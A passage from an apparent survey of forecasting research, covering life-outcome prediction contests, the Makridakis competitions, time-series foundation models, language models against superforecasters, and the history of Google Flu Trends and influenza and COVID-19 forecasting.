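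Sivak and colleagues simulated this kind of chance to estimate a ceiling for the F1 score. They created an artificial population from the ages, partnerships and intentions of real women in the survey. In the simulation, every woman who had a partner and wanted a child within three years tried continuously to conceive. Random draws, based on medical research, determined how fertile each woman was, when she conceived and whether the pregnancy survived. The researchers added some births from failed contraception, then tested how well a model given each woman's age, partnership and intention could predict the results.

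If 1% of births come from failed contraception, the ceiling is 0.94 for a population like the survey's and 0.96 for one like the registers'. If the share is 17%, the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned, the ceilings are 0.86 and 0.88. Chance of this kind therefore accounts for between a quarter and three fifths of the gap between the best survey model and a perfect score, and for less than a third of the gap for the best register model.

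These ceilings could be wrong in either direction. The simulation leaves out that real couples separate, change their minds or put off trying, which makes the ceiling too high. But health records or genetic data might reveal some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as random, which would make the ceiling too low. The ceiling for the registers also assumes that the forecaster knows everyone's intentions, which the registers do not record, so a team with only register data might never get close to it, even with a perfect method.

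### Why the forecasts fell short

After the Fragile Families Challenge, Sara McLanahan, one of its organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a large part in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out important variables, and that it was too early to know which. To investigate, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They mainly chose children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best model predicted. The lead interviewer did not know the child's actual or predicted grades, to avoid steering the conversation towards an explanation.

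Some of the surprises came from events after the last survey the teams could use. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually left school. Charles, who attended school online, moved from the family dining room to the basement and spent much of the term playing video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but his was 1.75. After his mother stopped him from working in the basement, his grades recovered.

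In other cases, the survey did not record relevant facts that already existed at age nine. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning while her mother was in trouble. Hennessey answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative option available. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police, but the model could not distinguish her from children whose mothers were merely distant.

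These accounts show how a forecast can fail, but not how often each cause matters. Once a child's grades are known, it is easy to find something in the child's life that seems to explain them, but other children may have lost a parent without falling behind. The important facts differed from family to family, and Lundberg's team did not find a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

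Recording all such facts in a survey would create another problem. Each new variable can lower the irreducible error, but it also gives the model more to learn from the same number of cases. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that if an expert cut the Fragile Families data to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a linear model would still have to estimate 500,500 coefficients from 2,121 training cases. Small samples are therefore a plausible part of the explanation in the American study. They are a weaker explanation in the Dutch contest, where the best register model gained little from its last few million cases.

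The choice of method seems to matter less than the data. In the Dutch contest, very different techniques produced similar scores, and 21% of the people in the register test group who had a child were missed by all five leading models. Averaging or combining the models did not help. This is good evidence that no other standard technique would have done much better. But every team had the same records, so their agreement cannot show whether the models missed those births because of chance or because the records lacked the relevant information.

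Newer methods have been tested less. One Dutch team turned people's records into short written biographies and trained a language model on them, reaching an F1 score of 0.57. Limited computing power kept each biography to about three pages. The team had also inserted a conventional model's prediction into the text, and it attributed most of the accuracy to that prediction. The contest therefore provides little evidence about what language models could do with full records.

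### More optimistic results

The best-known promising result comes from life2vec, a transformer that Savcisens and colleagues trained on Danish labour and health records. It processes the events of a person's life as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that it predicted deaths with an accuracy of about 78% and beat simple baseline models. As with births, the accuracy figure means little unless one knows what share of the test group died.

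The Dutch contest provides a more direct comparison. One team trained a model of the same type on about 19 million life sequences, then adapted it to predict births. Its F1 score was 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of the winning model, a set of decision trees that used about 100 variables chosen by hand. The sequence model therefore had no advantage in predicting births, though such models may have one for outcomes such as death, where the order of illnesses could matter more.

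New kinds of data may improve predictions more than new models do. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models given essays by Britons born in 1958 predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. An essay may contain information that survey questions miss. But the study covers one generation in one country, and it does not show which features of the essays made the predictions accurate.

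### What the results imply about theory

By 2020, researchers had published more than 750 articles based on the Fragile Families data, yet nobody could use those data to predict the children's lives accurately. Salganik and colleagues accept that this may mean social scientists understand less than they thought. They also point out that understanding can mean knowing causes or describing differences between groups, neither of which requires accurate predictions for individuals.

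A theory can be correct and useful for policy even if it hardly improves the forecast for any one child. Suppose that some cause raises the grades of half the children by 0.2 points, and that grades have a standard deviation of 0.7. Knowing which children it affected would give an R² of only 0.02, but a school authority could still raise the average grade by extending the benefit to everyone.

In the Dutch contest, theory helped mainly by guiding what to measure. Intentions are central to theories of why people have children, and researchers had included questions about them in the survey. The registers exist for purposes such as taxes and benefits, not to explain births. Theory may also have helped to select variables. The winning survey model used 86 variables that the team had chosen on theoretical grounds and scored 0.76, while the best model that used every variable scored 0.71. The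 test included only 395 people, so that difference could easily be luck.

### Why a low score does not prove unpredictability

The best score in a contest shows only that an outcome is at least that predictable, because a later team may do better with a better method, more cases or a more informative question. Without the two questions about children, the Dutch survey would have made births look considerably less predictable than they are. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that researchers can conclude that an outcome is inherently unpredictable only if they show that the models were close to the best possible for the data, and that no missing or badly measured variable caused the poor predictions. The Fragile Families Challenge met neither condition.

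Six outcomes for American teenagers also do not represent life in general. Adolescence is an unsettled age, and the study's sample included, by design, many poor families with unstable circumstances. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite research on people in their forties in which the R² for hourly wages was 0.53, although total income and employment were much harder to predict. In the study of 484 outcomes, facts about parents were also generally more predictable than facts about their children.

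In another way, the contests made prediction easier than it is in practice, because the withheld outcomes came from the same years as the training data. A child welfare office has to train a model on data from children who have already grown up, then apply it to children who are not yet teenagers.

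## Forecasting contests on business data and world events

Unlike the contests on individual lives, contests on business data withhold the later values in each series. The organisers publish the series up to a certain date, collect the teams' forecasts, and compare them with the values that follow.

### The Makridakis contests

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised the best-known of these contests since 1982. The first, M1, used 1,001 business, economic and demographic series, and M3, in 2000, used 3,003. In both, complicated statistical models were generally no more accurate than simple ones such as exponential smoothing. The most accurate method in M3, called Theta, is equivalent to exponential smoothing with a fixed slope added.

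The M4 competition, held in 2018, used 100,000 time series. Its main benchmark averaged three versions of exponential smoothing. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, had errors about 10% smaller than the benchmark's. In his hybrid method, exponential smoothing tracked the level and seasonal pattern of each series, and a neural network trained on many series together predicted how the series would develop. Petropoulos and colleagues note that the top entries all combined several methods. The six entries that used machine learning alone did worse than the benchmark. Most of the series had between a few dozen and a few hundred values, so each one gave a flexible method little to learn from.

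A machine learning method won the M5 contest in 2020. Teams forecast 28 days of Walmart sales in 42,840 series, which covered 3,049 products in ten stores and totals by department, store and state. They had more than five years of daily sales, prices, and a calendar of holidays and other events. The winning team averaged several sets of decision trees trained across many products. Its error was 22% smaller than that of the best benchmark, which was again a form of exponential smoothing. The lead was over 50% for Walmart's total sales but only about 3% for a single product in a single store, where chance matters most. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 5,500 teams beat the benchmark.

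Training across products helps because each product's record contains few informative days. Suppose a shop has discounted a product on nine days, and its daily sales vary by about 2 units for other reasons. Averaging over those nine days estimates the discount's effect with a typical error of 2/√9, or 0.67 units. Pooling 400 such products reduces this error to 2/√3,600, or 0.03. However, products respond differently. If the true effect varies by 0.3 units between products, the pooled estimate is wrong by about 0.3 for a typical product, less than half the error of an estimate from that product alone. With 100 discount days per product, the separate estimates would have an error of 0.2 and be more accurate than the pooled one.

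The M6 contest tested financial forecasts live for a year, starting in 2022. Every month, 163 teams estimated the chances that each of 100 shares and funds would finish in the top fifth by return, the next fifth, and so on. Assigning a 20% chance to each fifth would have beaten more than three quarters of the teams, and the best team improved on that score by only about 2%. Teams with better forecasts did not generally make better investments. The accounting patterns that predicted share returns had shown their small advantage over decades, so a one-year contest could easily have missed an advantage of that size.

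### Foundation models against statistical methods

The M5 winners pooled sales data from one retailer. Time-series foundation models train on series from many fields, then forecast a new series from its recent values without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. Three public benchmarks compare these models. GIFT-Eval covers 97 tasks, fev-bench also tests whether models can use additional variables, and TIME uses data that earlier benchmarks rarely or never included.

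GIFT-Eval divides a model's error on each task by the error of the seasonal naive method, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, such as last Monday's sales for next Monday. It then takes the geometric mean over all tasks, so that halving the error on one task and doubling it on another gives 1. Chen and Wang compiled the following scores for forecasts of the whole range of outcomes in July 2026:

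| Method | How it learns | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | Repeats the last cycle | 1.000 |
| Auto-ARIMA | Fits a statistical model to each series | 0.912 |
| DLinear | Trains a linear model for each task | 0.846 |
| N-BEATS | Trains a neural network for each task | 0.816 |
| Moirai-2.0 | Foundation model | 0.516 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Foundation model | 0.490 |
| Chronos-2 | Foundation model | 0.485 |

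By September, Google's TimesFM-3.0 led with 0.456, according to *t0* (2026), a paper on a rival model. The paper also reports that foundation models systematically outperform traditional statistical systems on these benchmarks. The gaps between the leading models are small, often a few percent or less.

The scores in the table partly reflect how badly the seasonal naive method expresses uncertainty. In *Timestral* (2026), Chronos-Bolt, an older foundation model, beat this method on TIME by 38% when the score covered the whole range of outcomes and by 27% when it covered a single value. On fev-bench, Chronos-Bolt led by 39% and 27%, and a newer model, TiRex-2, led by 46% and 34%.

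The lead also holds across different kinds of series. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divided the short-range tasks of GIFT-Eval into eight types. TimesFM-3.0's errors were between 30% and 49% smaller than the seasonal naive method's, and it also beat three other simple rules on every type. The rule that came closest on any type was continuing the average past slope, with an error 0.81 times the seasonal naive method's, compared with 0.60 times for TimesFM-3.0.

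The gains varied much more in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026). When forecasting Poland's electricity load 12 hours ahead, the best foundation models had errors of about 4%, compared with 14% for ARIMA and 13% for a running average. The ARIMA model probably missed the daily cycle in electricity use, since it did worse than a running average, so this comparison makes the foundation models look better than they should. For a fund that tracks the S&P 500, a forecast of the next day's price based on the current price and the past trend had an error of 0.79%, and the best foundation model had an error of 0.80%. A year ahead, the foundation model did better, with an error of 8.3% against 9.7%. But the fund's prices have been public since 1993, so some of the models may have been trained on the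 prices they were forecasting.

### When the test data are in the training data

A leak occurs when a model has already seen the outcomes it has to predict. Chen and Wang distinguish this from training on earlier parts of the same series, which any forecaster may do. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye report in *Severe but Harmless* (2026) that standard test sets appear verbatim in some of the public collections developers use to train foundation models.

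Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), who built TIME, argue that leaks are harder to find in time series than in text. A column of numbers has no readable content to recognise, and the same data often circulate under different names and in different versions. A leak can also be indirect, as when a model is trained on one town's electricity demand for 2023 and tested on the next town's, which was driven by the same heatwaves. The developers of the three foundation models in the table reported no leaks, but Chen and Wang point out that these statements are not an independent audit.

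TIME's 50 data sets should reduce the problem, and newer foundation models also beat their predecessors on them, which suggests that the progress is real. But the models may already have seen some of this data in training, even if it is new to benchmarks. For example, TIME includes Covid hospital figures for 2020 to 2023 that European authorities had already published. Qiao's team also removed series that a statistical test could not distinguish from random noise. This makes sense for comparing models, but it means that the average gain does not apply to every series a company might want to forecast.

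Even without a leak, two zero-shot scores may measure different things. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* that some systems look up similar series while they forecast, and others use only the history of the series being forecast. They want the two kinds ranked separately.

### Averages that hide the difficult periods

A forecast can have a good average score even if it fails whenever conditions change. Bishi and colleagues cite a study of traffic speeds in which the average error was 3 mph overall but nearly 11 mph during transitions between traffic states, such as the start of a jam, when drivers and traffic controllers most need a forecast. If transitions took up a tenth of the time, an error of 2.1 mph the rest of the time would produce the 3 mph average.

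Their own tests show that a change of conditions often does no harm. They ran Chronos-2 and TimesFM on three sets of traffic data and compared weekdays with weekends, rush hours with quieter periods, and one group of sensors with another. In seven of the nine comparisons, the models did as well or better under the changed conditions. Both models first rescale the recent values by their own average and spread, and reverse this at the end. If a forecasting function *f* works this way, then for any positive *a* and any *b*

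f(ax + b) = a·f(x) + b

so a weekend with half the traffic but the same daily pattern looks the same to the network as a weekday.

A change in the pattern itself can still cause errors. In San Diego, weekends raised the models' errors by up to 29%, although they were the mildest of the three changes there by the usual statistical measures. The models received the last 512 readings, or 5.3 days at one every 15 minutes, so for much of Saturday their input contained no earlier weekend. A simple rule that used the date and time to choose between forecasts reduced the weekend error to 21.6 vehicles per 15 minutes, from 23.8 for TimesFM and 26.1 for Chronos-2. Networks trained on the local roads had even lower errors. On traffic speeds in Los Angeles, even the historical average beat Chronos-2, with an error of 4.19 mph against 4.65.

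Qiao and colleagues found another way that averages mislead. For series with large swings, foundation models tend to forecast a nearly flat line, which can score well for the same reason a smoothed weather forecast does. In one case, TimesFM-2.5 scored well even though its forecast missed the spikes that dominated the series.

A model's estimates of uncertainty can also be wrong even when its average error is low. In tests by Michael's team, TimesFM predicted traffic at a Romanian junction up to half an hour ahead, with ranges that should have contained 80% of the actual counts but missed about 93% of them. Coverage for Chronos-2's ranges stayed within six percentage points of the target, so not all foundation models have this weakness.

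### Language models and expert forecasters

Governments and companies often want forecasts of single events, such as an election or a ceasefire, for which no long data series exists. Language models can attempt these forecasts because their training data covers similar events and they can search the news. The best-known test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, models taking the test estimate the probabilities of events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. The "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the "dataset" questions are generated automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics.

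Language models are compared with a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters led the best language model by 0.017 points on the Brier score, equal to about a year of model progress at the time. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

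The humans made their forecasts in 2024 and answered none of the questions the latest systems faced. The institute therefore adjusts the scores for difficulty, using forecasters whose answers link the two sets of questions. Suppose an older model scored 0.12 on the 2024 questions and 0.15 on a later set. If the humans scored 0.09 on the 2024 questions and a new system scored 0.12 on the later set, the humans and the new system each beat the older model by 0.03, so the adjustment treats them as equal. This assumes the older model was equally good on both sets, which becomes harder to defend as the years pass. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

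Good Judgment, the company that employs the superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that they had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The objection is fair, although the company has a commercial interest in making it. The company also cited the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose professional forecasters had beaten language models "by a large margin" in every contest, though that was no longer true in 2026.

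Metaculus compares ten professionals with a team of the ten best automated forecasters, or bots, on the same new questions, which avoids relying on an old human baseline. On its scale, zero means a tie, and −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026 (95% interval −4.9 to 2.4), according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives their latest score as −0.26, which is far too close to zero to show that either side was better. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so the near tie depends on selecting the best ones.

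### Where the accuracy comes from

A language model's forecast may draw on facts from training, news it has looked up, how often similar events happen, or reasoning about the case at hand. Its total score does not show how much each contributed. As with births, a good score may also only mean that the events were rare. Always answering 10% gives a Brier score of 0.09 if 10% of the events in a test happen, while always answering 50% gives 0.25 if half of them do. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with such base-rate forecasts and lets them use only what they learned in training.

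*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) tests the value of searching by having the same models forecast the same 230 events with and without search tools. Removing the tools also makes a model forecast in one step instead of many, so the difference between the two scores may include the benefit of working longer.

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, which already combines many people's knowledge. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than they would have done by copying the price. None, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, reliably beat it. The tie between humans and machines on these questions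 is therefore weak evidence about the judgement of either.

Language models cannot rely on news or memory when they forecast events in a new simulated world. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran simulations of a city, a strategy game and an epidemic, wrote a report on each at one point in the run, and asked 24 language models what would happen next. They then replayed each world about 1,000 times from that point to find the true probabilities. Nobody had published these worlds, so the models could not have read about them.

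In the epidemic, 19 of the 24 models did better than simply adding the average number of new infections from the other simulated epidemics. Only 7 did better than the SIR equations, a textbook model in which people move from susceptible to infectious to recovered. Its central equation is

new infections per day = β × S × I / N

where S is the number of susceptible people, I the number of infectious people, N the population and β the rate of transmission. The equations used only the information in the report, so here a simple structural model beat most of the language models on equal terms.

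In the strategy game, the base rates from other games had an average squared error of 0.074, compared with 0.103 for the best language model. This comparison was less fair to the models, because they had not seen the other games. In the city, 17 of the 24 models beat the base rates. But every model greatly overestimated rare events there, giving them an average chance of between 5% and 30% when they happened in 1.5% of replays.

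Lee's team also told the models a later fact about the strategy game and let them revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models moved the probability in the right direction at least 86% of the time, but they misjudged how far to move it, so their accuracy did not improve on average. The team ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting. A model with more time to calculate might do considerably better, especially in the epidemic, where it could solve the equations itself.

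### Why the outcome must still be unknown

Waiting for events is slow, so many researchers use backtests, in which a model forecasts past events as if it did not know the outcome. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives the example of a question, dated 1 July 2026, about British economic growth figures that came out on 13 August. A researcher can block web pages published after 1 July but cannot remove what a model learned in training, so the question must be dated after training ended. Lee and colleagues add that, in a competition, nobody can rely on developers' statements about when training ended.

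A small leak can spoil the comparison. Suppose a language model with a true Brier score of 0.102 was trained on the answers to one question in six and predicts those perfectly. Its score falls to 0.085, which would have erased the superforecasters' lead of 0.017. Searches can leak answers too, because a page with an old date may contain later edits. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that Metaculus does not accept backtests as proof that bots match the best humans, partly because many backtesting studies report leaks of their own.

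A clean test on real events therefore requires questions that nobody can yet answer. Simulated worlds also prevent leaks, but skill in a strategy game may not carry over to elections. However, Lee's team found that the models set the upper end of the likely range too low in long-range forecasts of both the strategy game and historical measles cases in the United States.

### Theory learned from text

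Time-series foundation models are the stronger evidence that general methods and large datasets work well for forecasting. They learn mainly from numbers and contain no theory of shopping or electricity use, yet they outperform statistical methods fitted to each series. They have some built-in assumptions, such as the rescaling of recent values, and people choose which series to give them. Still, for most routine business series, a company would gain little from first developing a theory of its customers.

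The success of language models is harder to interpret, because their training text includes economics textbooks, epidemiology papers and central banks' explanations of their own decisions. A model that forecasts an interest rate cut may be applying economic theory it learned from those texts. It may also be repeating other people's forecasts. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest rate decisions and cited market prices as a main source when explaining its forecasts.

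The contests therefore support Sutton's claim that general methods can overtake hand-built ones, but they cannot show that forecasters did not need the theory. To test that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical language models with and without the relevant textbooks and papers, then compare their forecasts on questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

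## Data-driven forecasts in public and commercial use

Unlike entrants in a forecasting contest, health agencies and companies have to keep forecasting while viruses, customers and their own data sources change. The best-known attempt to do this from data alone was Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015.

### How Google chose its search terms

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports on the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, but publishes them after a delay of one to two weeks. Google's engineers wanted to estimate the current share within a day by counting the searches people made when they felt ill. Such an estimate is known as a nowcast.

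In 2009 Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, described the method. They took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and tested each one separately in nine regions, fitting 450 million models of the form

logit(I) = α × logit(Q) + error

Here *I* is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, *Q* is the query's share of all searches, logit(p) means ln(p/(1 − p)), and α is a number fitted to the data. They ranked the queries by how well each matched official figures left out of the fitting, then added up the searches for the best ones. The combination worked best with 45 queries and got much worse after the 81st, "oscar nominations", was added. The procedure used no knowledge of influenza, yet all 45 queries concerned flu, its remedies or related illnesses. The next 55 included queries about high school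 basketball, which Americans play in the flu season.

The model's correlation with the official figures averaged 0.90 in the training data and 0.97 in 42 later weeks. The training data covered four winters and the test data a fifth, so a query that tracked winter instead of flu could pass both, because anything that rises every winter will roughly follow the flu. If the 128 training weeks had been independent, luck alone would not have produced such a close match. By the earlier formula for wide searches, the best of 50 million useless queries would then have reached a correlation of only about 0.53.

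### The misses of 2009 and 2012–13

In spring 2009, a new H1N1 virus, known as swine flu, reached the United States outside the usual flu season. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (2013), Olson, Konty and colleagues calculated how far doctor visits for flu-like illness rose above their normal level for the time of year. Google Flu Trends had detected about 3% of that rise.

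A team from Google and the CDC looked for the cause. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that people were searching less for complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis than the number of doctor visits would normally imply. Searches for such complications, often misspelt (as in "pnumonia"), had made up 42% of the searches in the model. In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 queries, most of which mentioned flu directly. The new model matched the spring wave well, but it had been trained on that wave. The autumn wave was a better test because most of it came after the new model was introduced. In that wave, the new model's typical error was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the old one.

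The new model later erred in the opposite direction, overestimating flu. For the week beginning 13 January 2013, Google estimated that 10.56% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while the official figure was 4.52%, according to *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues). *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

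Copeland's team at Google blamed news coverage that had led healthy people to search for flu. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned of this risk in 2009. Google's filter for sudden surges in searches was designed for surges of a few days, but this one lasted all season.

News coverage is a less convincing explanation for two years of overestimates. Google had also changed its search engine. It began suggesting related searches in 2011 and showing possible diagnoses in 2012 to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Someone with a cold could then follow a suggestion about flu and add to the count. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* attributes the errors at least partly to Google's own changes. Outsiders could not check this fully because Google kept its list of queries secret, fearing that publicity would distort the counts. When the *New York Times* printed one of the queries in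 2008, searches for it rose immediately.

Google had also left the 2009 model in place for four years. Copeland's team calculated what other versions would have estimated for the worst week. Refitting the same model to data up to 2012 reduced the estimate from 10.56% to 8.21%, and also giving each query its own weight reduced it to 5.82%. Newer data alone would have removed about two fifths of the error, and combining it with the better method would have removed nearly four fifths. These figures may overstate the improvement, because the engineers tried the alternatives after they knew what had gone wrong.

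### Last week's figure as a forecast

Once trained, Google's model did not use new official reports. Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared it with a rule that uses only those reports and predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points and Google's was 0.38. The CDC revises its figures as late reports arrive, so a forecaster at the time would have had slightly worse data. With the figures as first published, the errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google's model.

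Katsikopoulos and colleagues took this as evidence for simple rules. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, replied that the rule succeeds because it adapts quickly, which a complicated model can also do. The rule also predicts too few cases in a growing epidemic. If cases double every week, it always predicts half the true number. In response to critics, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) proposed a second rule that accounts for the latest trend.

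Google's defeat by last week's figure does not mean that searches contained no useful information. In 2015 Yang, Santillana and Kou, in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, combined searches with past official figures. Their model, ARGO, refits itself every week to the previous two years and drops queries that add nothing, keeping 14 out of 100 on average. The table gives typical errors relative to the rule that repeats last week's figure:

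| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's official figure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 4.45 |
| Official figures for the last three weeks | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| Those figures plus Google's estimate | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Yang's team designed ARGO after Google's failures were known and tested it on past seasons, which gave it an advantage over a system running live. But Kandula and Shaman (2019) reached similar conclusions in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*. They corrected Google's estimates using recent official figures and earlier estimates, which reduced the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first figures for the same weeks, and adding them to a standard statistical model improved forecasts up to four weeks ahead in most regions.

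Google adopted the same remedy in October 2014. *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014) announced a model that used official data throughout the season. In August 2015, Google closed the public site and offered its data to research institutions (Google, *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*, 2015).

The case is strong evidence against using search data without the official counts. It is much weaker evidence that theory improves forecasts, because neither ARGO nor the simple rule models how influenza spreads.

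### Influenza forecasts with and without a theory of infection

The CDC has run a flu forecasting exercise, now called FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. In the 2023–24 exercise, teams submitted forecasts every Wednesday of flu hospital admissions in each state for the current week and the next three (*Flusion*, 2024). Some teams use mechanistic models, which are structural models of how people infect one another, such as the SIR equations. Others use statistical models, which treat admissions as a series of numbers.

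FluSight scores the ranges that teams submit as well as their central forecasts. If an interval runs from *l* to *u* and should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, its score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval)

The score for an 80% interval is its width plus ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval. The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside, and lower scores are better. Suppose a team gives an 80% interval of 800 to 1,200 admissions, and 1,250 people are admitted. The score is 400 + 10 × 50 = 900. An interval of 700 to 1,300 would have scored 600. The full score combines several intervals with the error of the central forecast.

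*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* compared the entries with a baseline centred on no change from the latest figure. Only 6 of 23 models beat it in the first season, and 12 of 18 in the second. Mechanistic and statistical models were among both the best and the worst. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* lists the CDC's top five models for two seasons, and one mechanistic model, MOBS Gleam, appears in both lists, so models based on theory can forecast well. But the 2023–24 winner, Flusion, combines decision trees with a statistical time-series model and has no equations for infection. Its developers attribute its success mainly to training on several kinds of flu data from many places at once, much as the M5 winners pooled data across products.

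A correct theory of infection may help so little because nobody can measure all its inputs. In the SIR equations, early growth depends on the transmission rate multiplied by the share of people who are still susceptible. A rate of 0.5 per day with 80% susceptible gives the same early growth as a rate of 0.8 with 50% susceptible (both products are 0.4), so early case counts cannot distinguish the two epidemics. But if a quarter of infectious people recover each day, the first eventually infects about 51% of the population and the second about 32%. Past seasons can at least show which outcomes are common, but mechanistic models usually don't use data from them. Andronico, Paireau and Cauchemez (2024) point out in *Integrating information from historical data into mechanistic models for influenza forecasting* that such models can therefore produce epidemics unlike any on record. They built one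 that also uses earlier seasons.

The 2024–25 flu season was unusual, but learned models still did well. The season had two peaks, and weekly admissions exceeded 50,000 in February, compared with fewer than 30,000 at the peaks of the previous two seasons. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* describes Influpaint, which uses the same type of model as many image generators. Influpaint ranked 9th of 17 in 2022–23, when its 50% intervals contained only 36% of outcomes, but was among the top models in 2024–25. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports that another method beat both the baseline and one of the historically best FluSight models during the first five weeks of the 2024–25 season.

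Combining models has been more reliable than choosing between the two types. In 2017–18, an ensemble of 21 models, weighted by past accuracy, did better on average than every one of its components and came second in the CDC's contest, according to *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S*. If K forecasts each have an error variance of σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

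σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Averaging ten models reduces the error variance by 45% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and by 72% if the correlation is 0.2. Models built on different principles are likely to make less similar errors, so a mechanistic model can improve an ensemble even if it is no more accurate than the statistical ones. *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness* found that a combination of both types was the most accurate overall in 2016–17. Manual adjustments by experts also improved the forecasts, which suggests that the experts had information that was not in the models.

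### Forecasting a new disease

COVID-19 forecasters had no past seasons to learn from, so theory should have had an advantage over data alone. In April 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington fitted a bell-shaped curve to daily deaths and predicted about 60,000 US deaths by early August, but the actual number was over 150,000. Fitting this curve meant assuming that deaths would fall much as they had risen, whatever people did after the peak. In May the institute added transmission equations to its model.

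The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined weekly forecasts from dozens of teams into an ensemble, had mixed results. In 2022 Estee Cramer and colleagues published an evaluation of 27 models that had forecast deaths. About two thirds beat a no-change baseline, and the ensemble was the most consistently accurate. One of the better individual models, from the University of Massachusetts, combined equations for transmission with statistical estimates of how the transmission rate changed over time. The hub's forecasts of cases were less successful, especially when cases rose or fell quickly.

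Castle cites work she collaborated on, which showed that statistical models outperformed epidemiological ones in some periods of the pandemic. These models adapted quickly to the latest figures and did not require an explanation of why people had changed their behaviour. But Castle notes that simple rules cannot estimate the effect of a new policy, such as closing schools.

### Electricity demand in a lockdown

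The pandemic was also a structural break for forecasts unrelated to disease. Electricity companies predict demand from the weather, the calendar and recent consumption. When France went into lockdown in March 2020, offices and factories closed, and models trained on normal working days predicted too much demand.

David Obst, Joseph de Vilmarest and Yannig Goude tested several ways to correct the model in a study published in 2021. One used a procedure called a Kalman filter to adjust the model's coefficients after each new observation. Like the no-change forecast after a structural break, this method does not require knowing why demand fell, but it can correct the forecasts only after the errors have begun.

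The researchers also corrected their forecasts using data from Italy, which had locked down about a week before France. They used the change in Italian demand to predict the change in France. Both corrections greatly reduced the errors, and combining forecasts reduced them further. The Italian data were useful only because the researchers knew that lockdown was the cause. They could not have found a similar period in French records, because there had never been one.

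### Zillow's house-buying business

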